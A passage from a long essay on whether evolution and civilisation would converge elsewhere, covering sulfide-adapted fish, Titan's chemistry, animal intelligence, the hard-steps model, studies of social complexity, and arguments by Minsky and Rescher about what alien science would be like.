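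The other study covers more distant relatives in a harsher environment. Several lineages of livebearing fish have moved into springs rich in hydrogen sulfide, a gas that stops cells from using oxygen and kills most animals at very low concentrations. Tobler, Greenway and Kelley (2026), in *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, examined ten of these lineages, which span 40 million years of evolution, along with ten relatives from ordinary water. They measured how active 11,390 genes were in the gills of 118 fish. For each of the 45 pairs of spring lineages, they counted the genes whose activity had shifted in both.

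The number of these shifts that a pair of fish shared ranged from 0 to 412. Fish from springs with more similar water and climate shared more of them, while closer relatives did not clearly share more than distant ones. The pair that shared the most belonged to different genera. Tobler and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like accident is a predictable response to differences between springs that biologists usually ignore.

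This seems to contradict Ord and Summers, who found that repeated evolution becomes rarer among more distant relatives. The likely explanation is that all these fish inherited the machinery that hydrogen sulfide attacks, which nearly all animals share, and an ancient set of enzymes that breaks the gas down. Evolution mostly had to adjust the activity of existing genes, so 40 million years of separation made little difference. The estimate for relatedness was also too uncertain to rule out a moderate effect. Because the study compared wild fish, some of the shared shifts could be direct reactions to the water instead of inherited changes, although experiments on one of the species suggest that most are inherited.

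These results support the second premise, that few good solutions exist, and make the fourth harder to establish. If outcomes follow the environment closely, evolution is more predictable than a simple comparison of lakes and streams would suggest, but predicting it requires much more information about each place. Two planets that astronomers call Earth-like could differ far more than two sulfide springs do.

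### Other solvents and other chemistries

The comparisons so far assume life that uses water and proteins. On Titan's surface, methane forms clouds, rain, rivers and seas, as water does on Earth. But liquid methane does not dissolve salts, and fatty molecules in it would not form membranes like those around our cells. The surface is also extremely cold, at about 94 kelvin. A reaction with an energy barrier of 50 kilojoules per mole, which is typical for an enzyme, might take one second at 25°C. At 94 kelvin, it would take more than 20 times the age of the universe. To run as fast as it does at 25°C, it would need a barrier of only about 16 kilojoules per mole, so life there would have to use much weaker bonds or very different reactions.

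Life could also have an unfamiliar chemistry on a warm, wet planet. *Alternative Pathways in Astrobiology* argues that a young planet's chemistry produces a messy mixture, and that the molecules life on Earth uses are only a small part of it. Which molecules persist and build up depends on temperature, pressure, light and minerals. A molecule that had an advantage on the early Earth might have had none elsewhere, or might never have formed there. The argument is plausible, but nobody has yet built or found a living system based on other molecules, so it shows only that other chemistries deserve consideration.

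The review acknowledges that finding alien life with unfamiliar molecules would not settle the matter either. The organisms might have started with the same molecules as life on Earth and added new ones later. Some bacteria on Earth use one or two amino acids beyond the standard 20.

Predictions about particular molecules, such as DNA, opsins, ATP and the 20 amino acids, are the most likely to fail if the chemistry changes. Some mechanisms would fail too. Liquid methane does not dissolve charged particles, so it barely conducts electricity. Cells could not pump protons through it as ours do through water, and animals could not sense objects in it as electric fish do. A living thing would still need a boundary and a source of energy, but neither would have to resemble ours.

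Predictions based on geometry and mechanics hold up much better. An animal that doubles in every dimension becomes eight times as heavy, whatever it is made of. A lens of any transparent material can focus light if it bends light more than its surroundings do, and diffraction limits its sharpness in the same way. Liquid methane flows more easily than water, but a spindle shape would still reduce the drag on a large, fast swimmer. McGhee's forecast of streamlined swimmers on Europa would therefore still hold if life there had a completely different biochemistry. However, Europa may not have any large, fast swimmers, because they would need a lot of energy and an ocean under ice may supply very little.

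## Is human-like intelligence a repeated outcome or a single event?

Biologists who call intelligence convergent and those who call it unique often mean different abilities. Flexible problem-solving and simple tool use have evolved in several lineages, but language and cumulative technology, as far as anyone knows, have evolved only in ours. Humans are also the only species to have built an advanced civilisation.

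### Four abilities

Flexible problem-solving means dealing with situations for which an animal has no ready-made response. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) gives many examples, including ravens that plan ahead, cockatoos that raid booby-trapped rubbish bins, and octopuses that solve puzzles, unscrew jars and escape from aquarium tanks.

In a 2017 experiment, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught ravens to open a box of food by dropping a stone into it. They then showed the birds the box without a stone and took it away. Later they offered a tray holding the stone and some useless objects, and brought the box back after a delay. The ravens usually picked the stone, even when they had to wait 17 hours to use it. Bonobos and orangutans had passed a similar test in 2006. Ravens don't normally use tools in the wild, so they were probably not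 relying on an inherited habit. But critics suggested that they simply preferred an object that had earned them food in training.

Chimpanzees, crows, dolphins and octopuses all use tools. Some dolphins off Western Australia cover their snouts with sponges to search the seabed, and some octopuses carry shells as shields. In 2002 Alex Weir and colleagues gave a captive New Caledonian crow named Betty a straight piece of wire, which she bent into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Biologists reported in 2016 that wild-caught crows of the same species often bend their stick tools. Betty may therefore have applied an old habit to a new material, which is flexible but less impressive than the insight into how hooks work that she first seemed to show.

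The evidence that language evolved more than once is much weaker. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, explain that animals mostly signal about the present situation, whereas people can talk about absent or imaginary things, using arbitrary symbols and phrases nested inside other phrases. Some animals can learn parts of this. An African grey parrot named Alex could count and identify objects. In the 1980s Louis Herman's team taught a dolphin a gestural language in which word order mattered, and she could distinguish an instruction to take a surfboard to a person from one to take the person to the surfboard. But people invented these systems, and biologists know of no wild animal with anything comparable.

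Prokopenko and colleagues think language is hard to evolve because a code and its interpreter depend on each other. Using words and understanding them are each useless until someone else can do the other. In an invented example, using words takes a speaker 1 unit of effort and brings a benefit of 10 units multiplied by the share of the group that understands. Speaking is then worth the effort only if more than a tenth of the group understands. This would be a serious obstacle in a large group of strangers, but in a family of eight, one relative who understands would be enough. The researchers present their wider theory as a conjecture. It also covers the genetic code, which has the same kind of circularity.

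In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues used a three-stage puzzle box to test the ability to develop cumulative technology. Each stage gave a better reward and could be solved only after the one before. After 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the final stage. Three- and four-year-old children had two and a half hours, but in five of eight groups at least two children reached it. The children who did best had received more instruction from others, copied more and shared more.

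Chimpanzees have some of this ability. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that 66 chimpanzees had failed to solve another puzzle in three months, but 14 learned the solution after the researchers trained one member of each group to demonstrate it. Chimpanzees can therefore learn a skill that they seem unable to invent. Nobody has found a chimpanzee population that has built on such skills to develop anything like human technology.

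### Did birds and mammals evolve complex brains separately?

Mammals do much of their complex thinking with the neocortex, a sheet of brain tissue with six layers of neurons. Birds have clusters of neurons instead, and for much of the twentieth century anatomists assumed that birds acted mostly by reflex. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that the clusters contained circuits much like those in the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the circuits from a common ancestor that lived about 320 million years ago. Luis Puelles later found that the clusters and the neocortex grow from different parts of the embryo's brain and concluded that they had evolved separately.

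In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues traced how these circuits form in chicks, mice and geckos. In all three animals, one group of neurons receives information from the senses, a second combines it and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. The researchers marked new neurons at different stages of the chick's development to see when and where each group formed. In the main bird circuit, the neurons that receive sensory information form first, but in mice they form after other neurons in the circuit. The two circuits also grow from different regions of the embryonic brain, as Puelles had found.

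Two other studies published in *Science* that month compared the cells themselves. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba et al., 2025) found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, with mammals and reptiles, but that many excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, have diverged. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck et al., 2025) found the same pattern in the stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses.

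In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, who worked on the chick study, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison fits well because birds and bats separately evolved wings from the same inherited forelimb, and birds and mammals likewise built their circuits from inherited neurons in an inherited region of the brain. Because the origins were partly independent, they are better evidence of a repeated outcome than two closely related apes would be, but weaker than two unrelated lineages.

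These studies also examine sensory circuits, in species not known for their intelligence. They show that similar circuits can evolve along different routes, but they don't show when ravens or apes became able to plan. Their common ancestor may already have been able to learn flexibly with a simpler brain, in which case both groups improved on an inherited ability.

The octopus is a more independent case because its lineage split from ours about 600 million years ago. Its brain looks nothing like a vertebrate's, although both consist of neurons. The neurobiologist Maria Tosches told Quanta Magazine that vertebrates have few ways to build an intelligent brain, but called the situation outside vertebrates "a wild west". If octopuses are a guide, problem-solving is likely to evolve again wherever active animals have something like nerve cells, in brains of very different forms.

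### Is there a trend towards human-like intelligence?

Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, argues that the fossil record shows no general trend towards human-like intelligence, which he defines as the ability to build radio telescopes. He calls the belief that other species are evolving towards it the Planet of the Apes Hypothesis, after the film in which apes take over humanity's role. By contrast, the astronomer Frank Drake, who ran the first radio search for alien civilisations, thought the fossil record showed brains growing steadily in all varieties of animals.

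The usual evidence for such a trend is the encephalisation quotient, which compares the weight of an animal's brain with the weight expected for its body size. In one version, an animal eight times as heavy as another should have a brain four times as heavy. This measure has risen steeply over the past 200 million years in the lineage that led to humans. Lineweaver objects that people chose it because humans score so highly on it, and that a plot of relative nose length would show an equally impressive trend towards elephants. Most lineages that split from ours kept roughly the same relative brain size.

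Brains did grow in some other lineages, including birds and dolphins. Lineweaver attributes this mainly to shared ancestry. These animals inherited heads, brains and the same genetic "toggle switches" for modifying them, so some of the same changes were likely to evolve more than once. He also points out that a large brain isn't enough for technology, since dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years and haven't built a radio telescope.

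Lineweaver argues that if human-like intelligence were so useful, it should have evolved separately on several long-isolated continents. Australia, South America and Madagascar were each largely cut off from other land for tens of millions of years, and none produced its own technological species. If each had a 90% chance of producing one, the chance that all three would fail would be only 1 in 1,000. If each had a 20% chance, it would be about 51%. The continents are therefore strong evidence against human-like intelligence being almost inevitable over such periods, but weak evidence that it is extremely unlikely on a whole planet.

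The astronomer Carl Sagan was looking for any creature that could build a radio telescope. He answered sceptics that many evolutionary routes, each unlikely, could together make such a creature fairly probable. For example, if there were a thousand independent routes with a 1 in 1,000 chance each, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63%. The biologist Ernst Mayr replied that high intelligence had evolved in only one of more than 28 animal phyla, or perhaps two if we count octopuses and their relatives. This shows that most lineages don't become intelligent, but Sagan's argument requires only one that does.

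Lineweaver adds that our closest relatives are on Earth, so if nothing here resembles us, nothing elsewhere will. This doesn't follow, because distant relatives can be more alike in a particular trait than close ones. Dolphins are more closely related to cows than to tuna, but their body shape is more like a tuna's.

Conway Morris takes the opposite view. In the University of Cambridge article on his book, he treats intelligence as convergent and extends his forecasts for Earth-like planets to include it. The article cites the social playfulness of octopuses and some birds, and says that limbs, brains and intelligence would be "almost guaranteed". It also lists tool-making among the things he considers inevitable once life exists. He accepts that this makes the absence of visible aliens very puzzling: "We should not be alone, but we are."

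His examples support the claim that some animals on an Earth-like planet would be playful, learn quickly and use tools, but they don't justify the same confidence about civilisations, because the octopuses and birds he cites haven't built any. He would also need evidence that such animals usually develop language and cumulative technology, but Earth provides only one case of this.

### Could intelligence disappear again?

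Cave fish lose their eyes and island birds lose their flight when these traits are no longer a net benefit. Ćirković's *Permanence* examines the idea that intelligence could be lost in the same way. The idea comes from Karl Schroeder's 2002 novel of the same name, in which explorers find that all earlier star-faring species eventually lost their self-awareness. Intelligence helps a species cope with unforeseen situations, but in the novel, anything a species fully masters becomes instinct. Its descendants adapt directly to their surroundings and no longer need tools or culture.

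One of the novel's characters compares humans with crocodiles. People could live in a swamp with enough equipment, but over thousands of years a war or breakdown would disrupt the society that maintained the equipment. Crocodiles would then take over again, because they only have to swim and eat.

Ćirković thinks the scenario in which a technological species loses its intelligence has clear flaws but deserves study. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, so natural selection could favour a smaller brain if thinking stopped helping people to survive and reproduce. However, a technological species keeps creating new problems for itself, and it could notice its intelligence declining and act to prevent this. A species spread over many planets would also have to lose its intelligence on all of them.

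Even if intelligence is common among the founders of civilisations, it may not last in their descendants, so old civilisations may not share it. In Schroeder's story, some species keep making tools for millions of years after they stop being conscious. If that is possible, we cannot safely assume that old civilisations are even self-aware.

### Hard steps and our late arrival

Carter argued that observers usually take far longer to evolve than their stars last, and his argument became the hard-steps model. A hard step is a change that intelligent life requires but that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable, so most planets never complete even one. The model estimates when the steps would happen on the few planets that complete them all.

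If a planet is habitable for a time T and needs n hard steps in a fixed order, the average time of step number m on the lucky planets is

t = m × T / (n + 1)

On average, the steps divide the available time into equal parts, as points dropped at random on a line divide the line. A single step happens halfway through on average, and the last of four happens 80% of the way through. These averages are the same whether each step has a 1 in 100 chance or a 1 in a billion chance, so we could use our late arrival to infer how many hard steps there were, but not how rare intelligence is.

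On Carter's figures, humans appeared about halfway through Earth's habitable period, which best fits a single hard step. Later researchers have estimated that Earth will be habitable for only 5 or 6 billion years in total, much less than he assumed. That puts our arrival about 80% of the way through, which fits four hard steps. Mills and colleagues list the five most popular candidates for these steps as the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and differ by no more than a factor of two or three, roughly as the model predicts.

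Mills and colleagues nevertheless argue that there may have been no hard steps. The proposed steps look improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once, but some may have happened more often. For example, plants and most algae get their energy from structures called chloroplasts, which descend from bacteria that an ancestral cell took in more than a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar structures from other bacteria only 90 to 140 million years ago, though biologists had long treated the earlier event as unique. We know of just three such species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know they had existed.

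Human intelligence might also look unique because humans kept other species from evolving it or drove them to extinction. Mills and colleagues call this "pulling up the ladder" and mention Neanderthals as a possible case. This effect could explain why no other ape has a civilisation today, but not why Australia had no civilisation for tens of millions of years before people arrived.

Mills and colleagues attribute the timing to the slow rise of oxygen. People can't live permanently with less than about 53–59% of today's level, and the air has reliably contained that much for only the past 400 million years or so. For about the first 91% of Earth's history, humans could not have lived here, however quickly evolution worked. On this account, the other candidate hard steps that need oxygen also had to wait for a suitable environment. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative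 to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the environment caused long delays but keeps the hard steps. After photosynthesis began to produce oxygen, it took about half a billion years for the gas to build up in the air. After complex cells appeared, it took a billion years or more for their descendants to transform the planet. If D is the total time during which the next step could not yet occur, the average time of the last step becomes

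t = (n × T + D) / (n + 1)

If T is 5.7 billion years, D is 1.5 billion years and humans arrived after 80% of T, the best fit falls from four hard steps to about 2.7. Watson suggests that the hard steps were oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and the combination of traits that sets humans apart. He includes the human traits because he sees no reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years.

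This is a fair objection to the idea that oxygen alone explains our timing, but it doesn't show that the final step was improbable. If Earth has suited humans for 400 million years and will do so for another billion, we appeared less than a third of the way through that period. A single hard step would happen halfway through on average, but the timing could vary widely, and a moderately easy step could also take 400 million years. We can therefore infer very little from our arrival time about how likely the step from animals to civilisation was.

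Astronomers may be able to test the two accounts by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of other planets. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a hard step, oxygen-rich air should be rare. If Mills and colleagues are right, it should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Oxygen can also form without life, so Watson recommends looking for methane as well. A clear result would be evidence about the early steps but would provide little evidence about intelligence.

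### Would rare civilisations be more alike?

The claim that advanced civilisations are alike covers only those that exist, so it could be true even if only one planet in a billion produced one. Evidence that intelligence is rare therefore does not count against this claim, although it does undermine Conway Morris's claim that intelligence is almost guaranteed.

The few species that get through a strict filter will be alike only if the filter selects the same traits each time. Professional basketball players and lottery winners are both rare, but only the basketball players are unusually tall.

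The weighting used earlier for land worlds and oceans also applies to bodily traits. If the 10% of large-brained species that can grasp objects were 1,000 times as likely as the rest to develop advanced technology, they would again account for about 99% of civilisations. Making every species' chance a million times lower would make civilisations far rarer but would not change that share, because the share depends on how much the trait improves a species' chances relative to species without it.

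If Prokopenko and colleagues are right that language is a barrier every technological society has to cross, all civilisations will have some symbolic language. Sagan's many routes to intelligence, by contrast, would make civilisations more common but less alike, because species could reach intelligence with different bodies, senses and ways of life.

### What does technology require of a body?

We know of only one technological species, so we can't tell from its traits alone which ones technology requires. A better approach is to study animals that have some of the likely requirements but lack others.

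| Animal | How it handles objects | Learning from others | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Hands and feet | Young learn local tool habits | Up to about 50 years |
| Cockatoo | Beak and feet | Bin-opening spread between suburbs of Sydney | Several decades |
| Bottlenose dolphin | Mouth and snout | Calves learn to use sponges from their mothers | 40 years or more |
| Common octopus | Eight arms with suckers | Little opportunity, since it lives mostly alone | One to two years |

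Octopuses handle objects very well, but they die young and their parents don't live to teach them, so each one has to learn almost everything for itself. Dolphins live long, social lives, but they have nothing like a hand and can't use fire underwater. These comparisons suggest that a technological species needs a way to manipulate objects precisely, regular contact with others who have useful skills, and enough time to learn those skills and pass them on.

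Contact matters because a technique is more likely to survive when each generation has more pupils. If each generation has only one pupil, who has a 90% chance of learning the technique correctly, the technique has a 35% chance of surviving for ten generations. With three pupils who learn independently, the chance rises to about 99%. A long life gives each teacher more time to find pupils. Other arrangements might also work. For example, the young of a short-lived species could learn quickly from a large colony.

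Chimpanzees have all three traits and still lack advanced technology, so the traits are not sufficient. The puzzle-box experiment suggests that teaching, close copying and sharing explain much of the difference. Language makes all of these easier, but it may not have to be spoken, since deaf communities have developed complete sign languages.

Many other human traits are probably just ours. An elephant can grasp things with its trunk while standing on four legs, so a species doesn't have to walk upright to keep a grasping organ free. Making tools doesn't require exactly five fingers or two hands. Birds lay eggs and can raise and teach their young without milk. Even brain size may matter less than how the brain is built. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün told Quanta Magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same" as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one.

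## Would technology, science and social organisation follow similar paths?

A species with grasping limbs, long lives and good teachers still has to invent its technology. If there are only a few good ways to feed a city or govern a large population, separate societies should arrive at the same ones. Human history provides a partial test, because societies in the Americas and Eurasia developed almost entirely apart.

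### The Americas and Eurasia before 1492

People reached the Americas from Asia at least 15,000 years ago, and rising seas later covered the land route. After that, contact was limited to some traffic across the Bering Strait, brief Norse visits and probably a meeting with Polynesians.

| | Eurasia | The Americas |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | Wheat, barley, rice, millet | Maize, potatoes, beans, squash |
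| Cities | Many | Many, including Teotihuacan in Mexico, with around 100,000 people |
| Records | Several kinds of writing | Writing in Mexico and Central America, knotted cords in the Andes |
| Wheels | Carts, chariots, potter's wheels | Small wheeled figures, but no known carts |
| Metals | Bronze, then iron | Gold, silver, copper and some bronze, but no smelted iron |
| Draught animals | Oxen, horses, donkeys and camels | Dogs pulled light loads, but no animal pulled a plough or cart |

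Some human societies that developed separately became strikingly similar. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* reports that farming villages developed independently in about a dozen regions of the Old and New Worlds, and that many of these regions later developed cities. When Spanish soldiers reached the Aztec capital in 1519, they found a king, taxes, priests, markets and schools.

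Civilisations are more alike in what their tools and institutions do than in the form these take. The Incas governed perhaps ten million people without writing, as far as anyone knows, and their officials recorded numbers as knots on cords. Any large state probably needs some way to keep records, but the records don't have to be marks on a flat surface.

The lack of carts has an environmental explanation. Horses died out in the Americas about 10,000 years ago, and a cart is much less useful without a strong animal to pull it. But a wheelbarrow doesn't need an animal, and nobody in Mexico seems to have built one, although craftsmen there clearly understood wheels.

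These societies do badly on Powell and Mariscal's test of independence. Their people all belonged to one species, with the same hands, needs and capacity for language, and the first Americans brought fire, stone tools and dogs with them. The repeated rise of cities is therefore like the repeated evolution of *Anolis* lizards on Caribbean islands. It is good evidence of what humans tend to do, but weak evidence about species with different minds. The differences between these societies are more informative, because if people with the same minds could go without carts and iron for thousands of years, other species presumably could too. However, the Americans might have developed both with more time.

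Farming shows how much the starting point matters. Given a dozen independent origins of farming, the flat-prior estimate gives only about a 1 in 8,000 chance that nobody would farm in a replay starting at the end of the last ice age. But by then humans had existed for roughly 300,000 years without farming. All dozen origins came after the climate became more stable, so they probably shared a cause. On a planet whose climate never stabilised, the same people might never have farmed.

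### Do societies vary along one main dimension?

In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) tested whether the features of complex societies develop together or separately. They built the Seshat database with the help of historians and archaeologists. In each of ten world regions, they chose three areas, one where centralised societies had appeared early, one late and one in between. They recorded which societies had occupied each area at 100-year intervals, starting as early as 9600 BCE and ending as late as 1900 CE, for a total of 414 societies.

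The researchers collected 51 variables and combined them into nine characteristics: population, territory, size of the largest city, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing and record-keeping, types of literature, and money. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these characteristics, or score, that captured the most variation between societies. If the nine had been unrelated, the best score would have captured about 11% of the variation. It captured 77%, about what we would expect if every pair had a correlation of 0.74, though the actual correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.88. The team had expected to need two scores, one for scale and one for other kinds of complexity.

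They also left out each world region in turn, used the others to build formulas that predicted each characteristic from the rest, and tested the formulas on the omitted region. On their measure of accuracy, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The median ranged from 0.08 for Southeast Asia to 0.91 for North America. Turchin and colleagues suggest that predictions were worse for regions with fewer societies, and where small societies had adopted writing or money from larger neighbours without developing the other characteristics. The North American result is encouraging for defenders of convergence, because societies there had little chance to copy Eurasian ones for most of their history.

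Critics led by Tosh questioned the choice of variables and suggested adding population density. In *Reply to Tosh et al*, Currie, Turchin and colleagues answer that density is hard to interpret, since a small, simple society can be densely populated if it has rich resources. Their answer defends the score as a measure of complexity, but it also shows that societies differ in ways the score leaves out. None of the nine characteristics describes who may marry whom, who owns the land or what people believe. Lineweaver made a similar complaint about measuring animals by their relative brain size.

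The critics also objected that the team had filled gaps in the data with statistical estimates. Currie and colleagues reply that this produced few odd results, that their findings held up when they varied the procedure, and that entering guesses by hand would have been worse.

A single dimension could still contain distinct types of society. In *The two types of society*, Miranda and Freeman (2020) analysed 271 societies from an improved version of the database and found two clearly separate groups, which they divided into five smaller ones. Their study uses much of the same information, so it isn't an independent check. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* reports that six of the eight quantitative studies of social complexity it surveyed draw on Seshat.

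The data suggest that large human societies tend to need officials, records and infrastructure. Some of the reasons, such as the difficulty of coordinating millions of individuals, could apply to other species. This doesn't mean that every society becomes more complex. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* finds that societies often become smaller and simpler, though increases in complexity appear to be more common.

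### Simultaneous invention

Inventors sometimes reach the same idea independently at about the same time. In *Beyond Experience*, the philosopher Swartz (2001) lists Newton and Leibniz with calculus, Edison and Cros with the phonograph, Benz and Daimler with the petrol engine, and Gauss and Lobachevsky with non-Euclidean geometry. He thinks some people have made far too much of such cases by taking them as evidence that these inventions were bound to happen.

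The main weakness of simultaneous invention as evidence is that the inventors shared earlier knowledge. Newton and Leibniz had both studied Descartes' geometry, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population. Similarly, in reruns of the experiment in which bacteria evolved to grow on citrate, the ability evolved again only in cells that already had certain earlier mutations. Simultaneous inventions show that a step is likely once the earlier ones are in place, but they provide little evidence of how likely the earlier ones were.

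Swartz goes further and argues that science is no more inevitable than Beethoven's music. He thinks non-Euclidean geometry was an extraordinary achievement because it came two thousand years after Euclid's. He also points out that Leibniz, who invented calculus as Newton did, was not developing Newton's mechanics as well. He suggests that the modern scientific era might never have begun if Newton, a sickly child, had died young.

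A lack of preparation can also explain the long delay, since several people found non-Euclidean geometry within a few decades once mathematicians understood Euclid well enough. Newton's case is harder to judge. After he published his mechanics, nobody had any reason to invent it again, just as the first organisms to live on light may have prevented others from evolving the same ability. The absence of a second inventor is therefore weak evidence that nobody else could have done it.

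Inventions made on both sides of the Atlantic before 1492 are much better evidence. Swartz describes zero as a monumental breakthrough and notes that place-value notation, in which a digit's position determines its value, took thousands of years to emerge. Yet the Maya of Central America developed place-value notation with a zero independently of Eurasia. They counted mainly in twenties, while the Babylonians counted in sixties and we count in tens. Dennett would have predicted that the idea would recur with different bases and symbols.

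### Minsky's case for shared ideas

All these inventors had human minds. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the computer scientist Minsky (1985) gave two arguments that even unrelated minds would share some ideas. He called them economics and sparseness, and admitted that both were very weak.

The economic argument is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and that to manage them it has to represent objects, causes and goals, and remember which procedures worked. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion possible combinations of them. A mind that took in each scene only as a whole would almost never meet the same thing twice, so it could not learn from experience. Dividing the scene into objects lets the mind recognise parts it has met before.

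The sparseness argument is that very simple ideas have no close alternatives. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow tested this with Turing machines, which are simple computers that follow a short list of rules to read and write symbols. They examined the first few thousand possible machines, starting with the simplest. Some stopped, many erased their data, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting were all, in effect, counting, by repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one.

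There are far fewer simple sets of rules than possible patterns. About a million sets of rules can be written with 20 binary digits, but there are about 10^30 possible patterns of 100 binary digits. At most one in 10^24 of these patterns can come from rules that short, so a small change to such a pattern will almost never produce another with equally simple rules.

Arithmetic is equally rigid. If we decide that 139 and 145 are the same number, then their difference, 6, must equal zero, and 4 plus 5 must equal 3. Such a system works for adding hours on a clock, but not for keeping track of a herd or a store of grain. Minsky concluded that anything that resembles arithmetic is either identical to it or vastly more complicated, so an evolving mind would find ordinary arithmetic first.

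However, simplicity depends partly on the notation. Computer scientists have proved that switching from one general-purpose programming language to another adds at most a fixed length to the shortest program for any task. This matters little for long programs, but those in the experiment were so short that the added length could exceed their own. Minds built very differently from ours might find other things simple. Counting is so basic that they would probably still find it simple, but we should be less confident about slightly more complicated ideas. Minsky himself expected sparseness to fail at some point, because complicated ideas can vary in many ways.

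### Rescher's case for different sciences

In *The Realm of Facts*, the philosopher Rescher (2020) accepts that the laws of nature are the same everywhere but denies that this makes sciences alike. Inquirers who ask the same question will get the same answer, but they ask different questions depending on their senses, needs and surroundings. For example, a botanist, a painter and a woodcarver can study the same piece of driftwood and describe very different things.

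He expects alien science to differ from ours in three ways. It could use different mathematics. Creatures like jellyfish, living in a soupy sea with few solid objects, might compare amounts without counting, and their geometry might deal with how things connect instead of their sizes and shapes. It could also cover different topics. Porpoises might have an advanced theory of flowing water and no study of crystals, while mole-like creatures might never develop optics. Finally, it could use concepts that we lack, much as ancient doctors explained disease by an imbalance of bodily fluids and later ones by bacteria.

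Whiteson (2026) suggests in *Do aliens do physics?* that alien technologies could arise without theoretical understanding. People smelted iron and brewed beer for thousands of years without knowing any chemistry, although it is hard to see how anyone could build a radio telescope without scientific theory.

The argument is convincing about where a science starts but less convincing about where it ends up. Humans cannot see radio waves or feel most magnetic fields, yet we have detailed theories of both because we built instruments to detect them. The more a civilisation relies on instruments, the less its own senses limit what it can study. Its interests could still differ from ours, but an advanced civilisation has to produce and control many things, so it cannot avoid some questions. It would struggle to plan a bridge, for example, if it could only judge which of two piles was bigger.

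### Science in a dark ocean

A species in a dark ocean is a good test of both arguments. In *Wiggleworm Physics* (1962), the physicist Rothstein imagined intelligent worms living in cold, black mud on the sea floor. They have no hands and can sense only touch, temperature and chemicals.

The worms could get a sense of time from the order of their sensations and measure it by their heartbeats. Their bodies stretch too much to serve as rulers, so they would understand how places connect before they could measure distances. Pebbles and shells would give them the idea of a rigid object. They could also knock one pebble off another and use the time it took to settle as a clock.

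A species living in mud would find Newton's laws hard to discover, because mud slows a falling object so quickly that it hardly seems to accelerate. Chemistry would come early, since they could taste the results of reactions, and astronomy would come very late. They might define energy through heat and chemical change, whereas physicists on Earth first defined it through motion.

So far this supports Rescher, but Rothstein argues that the two sciences would converge over time. Human theories would eventually explain whatever the worms' theories did, at least as well, and vice versa. Once both species had explored the same parts of the universe, their theories would differ only in form. For example, in the 1920s physicists produced two versions of quantum mechanics, one based on waves and the other on tables of numbers called matrices. Swartz uses them to show how unrecognisable alien mathematics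 could be, but physicists soon proved that the two were equivalent.

However, Rothstein made the worms' progress easier by giving them exceptional curiosity and persistence, and by letting them leave the mud for water where they could discover sunlight. A species under 20 km of ice would have no sunlight, and it would have trouble making instruments without fire. Skeptic's *Family Resemblance* points out that tools are also harder to store in water. The worms get their metals by passing electric currents through chemicals, but nobody has shown that a species could develop this method without first having metal tools.

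It seems safe to predict that any species that develops advanced technology in an ocean under ice would have arithmetic and some way of budgeting scarce resources. Its physics might eventually resemble ours, but two civilisations could be at very different stages at any given time. For example, one under the ice might know far more about chemistry than we do but not know that stars exist.

### Communication and social life

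The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum thinks social life also follows general rules. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien*, he argues that complex life anywhere must have evolved by natural selection, which favours cooperation when it benefits everyone involved. He therefore expects some alien animals to be social and to communicate.

One of his examples comes from his own recordings. Dolphin whistles are much shorter and higher than wolf howls, but when he slowed one down, it sounded rather like a howl. Both animals call over long distances, through surroundings that distort and absorb sound, and a changing pitch preserves the message well. The two calls are fairly independent cases because, although both animals are mammals, dolphins whistle with their nasal passages and wolves howl with their voice boxes.

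Building a spaceship or a radio telescope requires many individuals to share a very large number of ideas. A species with 1,000 fixed signals can send only 1,000 messages, but if it can combine its signals in threes, it can send a billion. Kershenbaum reasons that a communication system flexible enough for engineering would probably have no upper limit on the number of possible messages, which would make it a language.

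Social life affects science too. Rothstein noted that if his worms laid eggs and abandoned them, their science might never get beyond what one worm could learn in a lifetime. He also doubted that an ant-like society would do as well as a society of generalists, because workers confined to one task would lack much of the experience that scientific ideas come from.

Kershenbaum raises the main objection to his own view, which is that we don't know what aliens would have instead of genes. Much of the cooperation on Earth is between relatives, and even here relatedness varies between species. Full human siblings share half their genes on average, full honeybee sisters share about three-quarters, and the offspring of an aphid that clones itself share nearly all. A species made up entirely of clones might have no families as we know them and little conflict between individuals. If offspring inherited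 their parents' memories, they would have less need for schools. Rescher imagines intelligent beings made of overlapping units, who might hardly be separate individuals.

The case that technological species would communicate is stronger than the case that they would form any particular kind of society. Unless one individual can do all the work, members of a technological species have to coordinate and pass on what they know. They could do this in families, colonies or some arrangement that doesn't exist on Earth.

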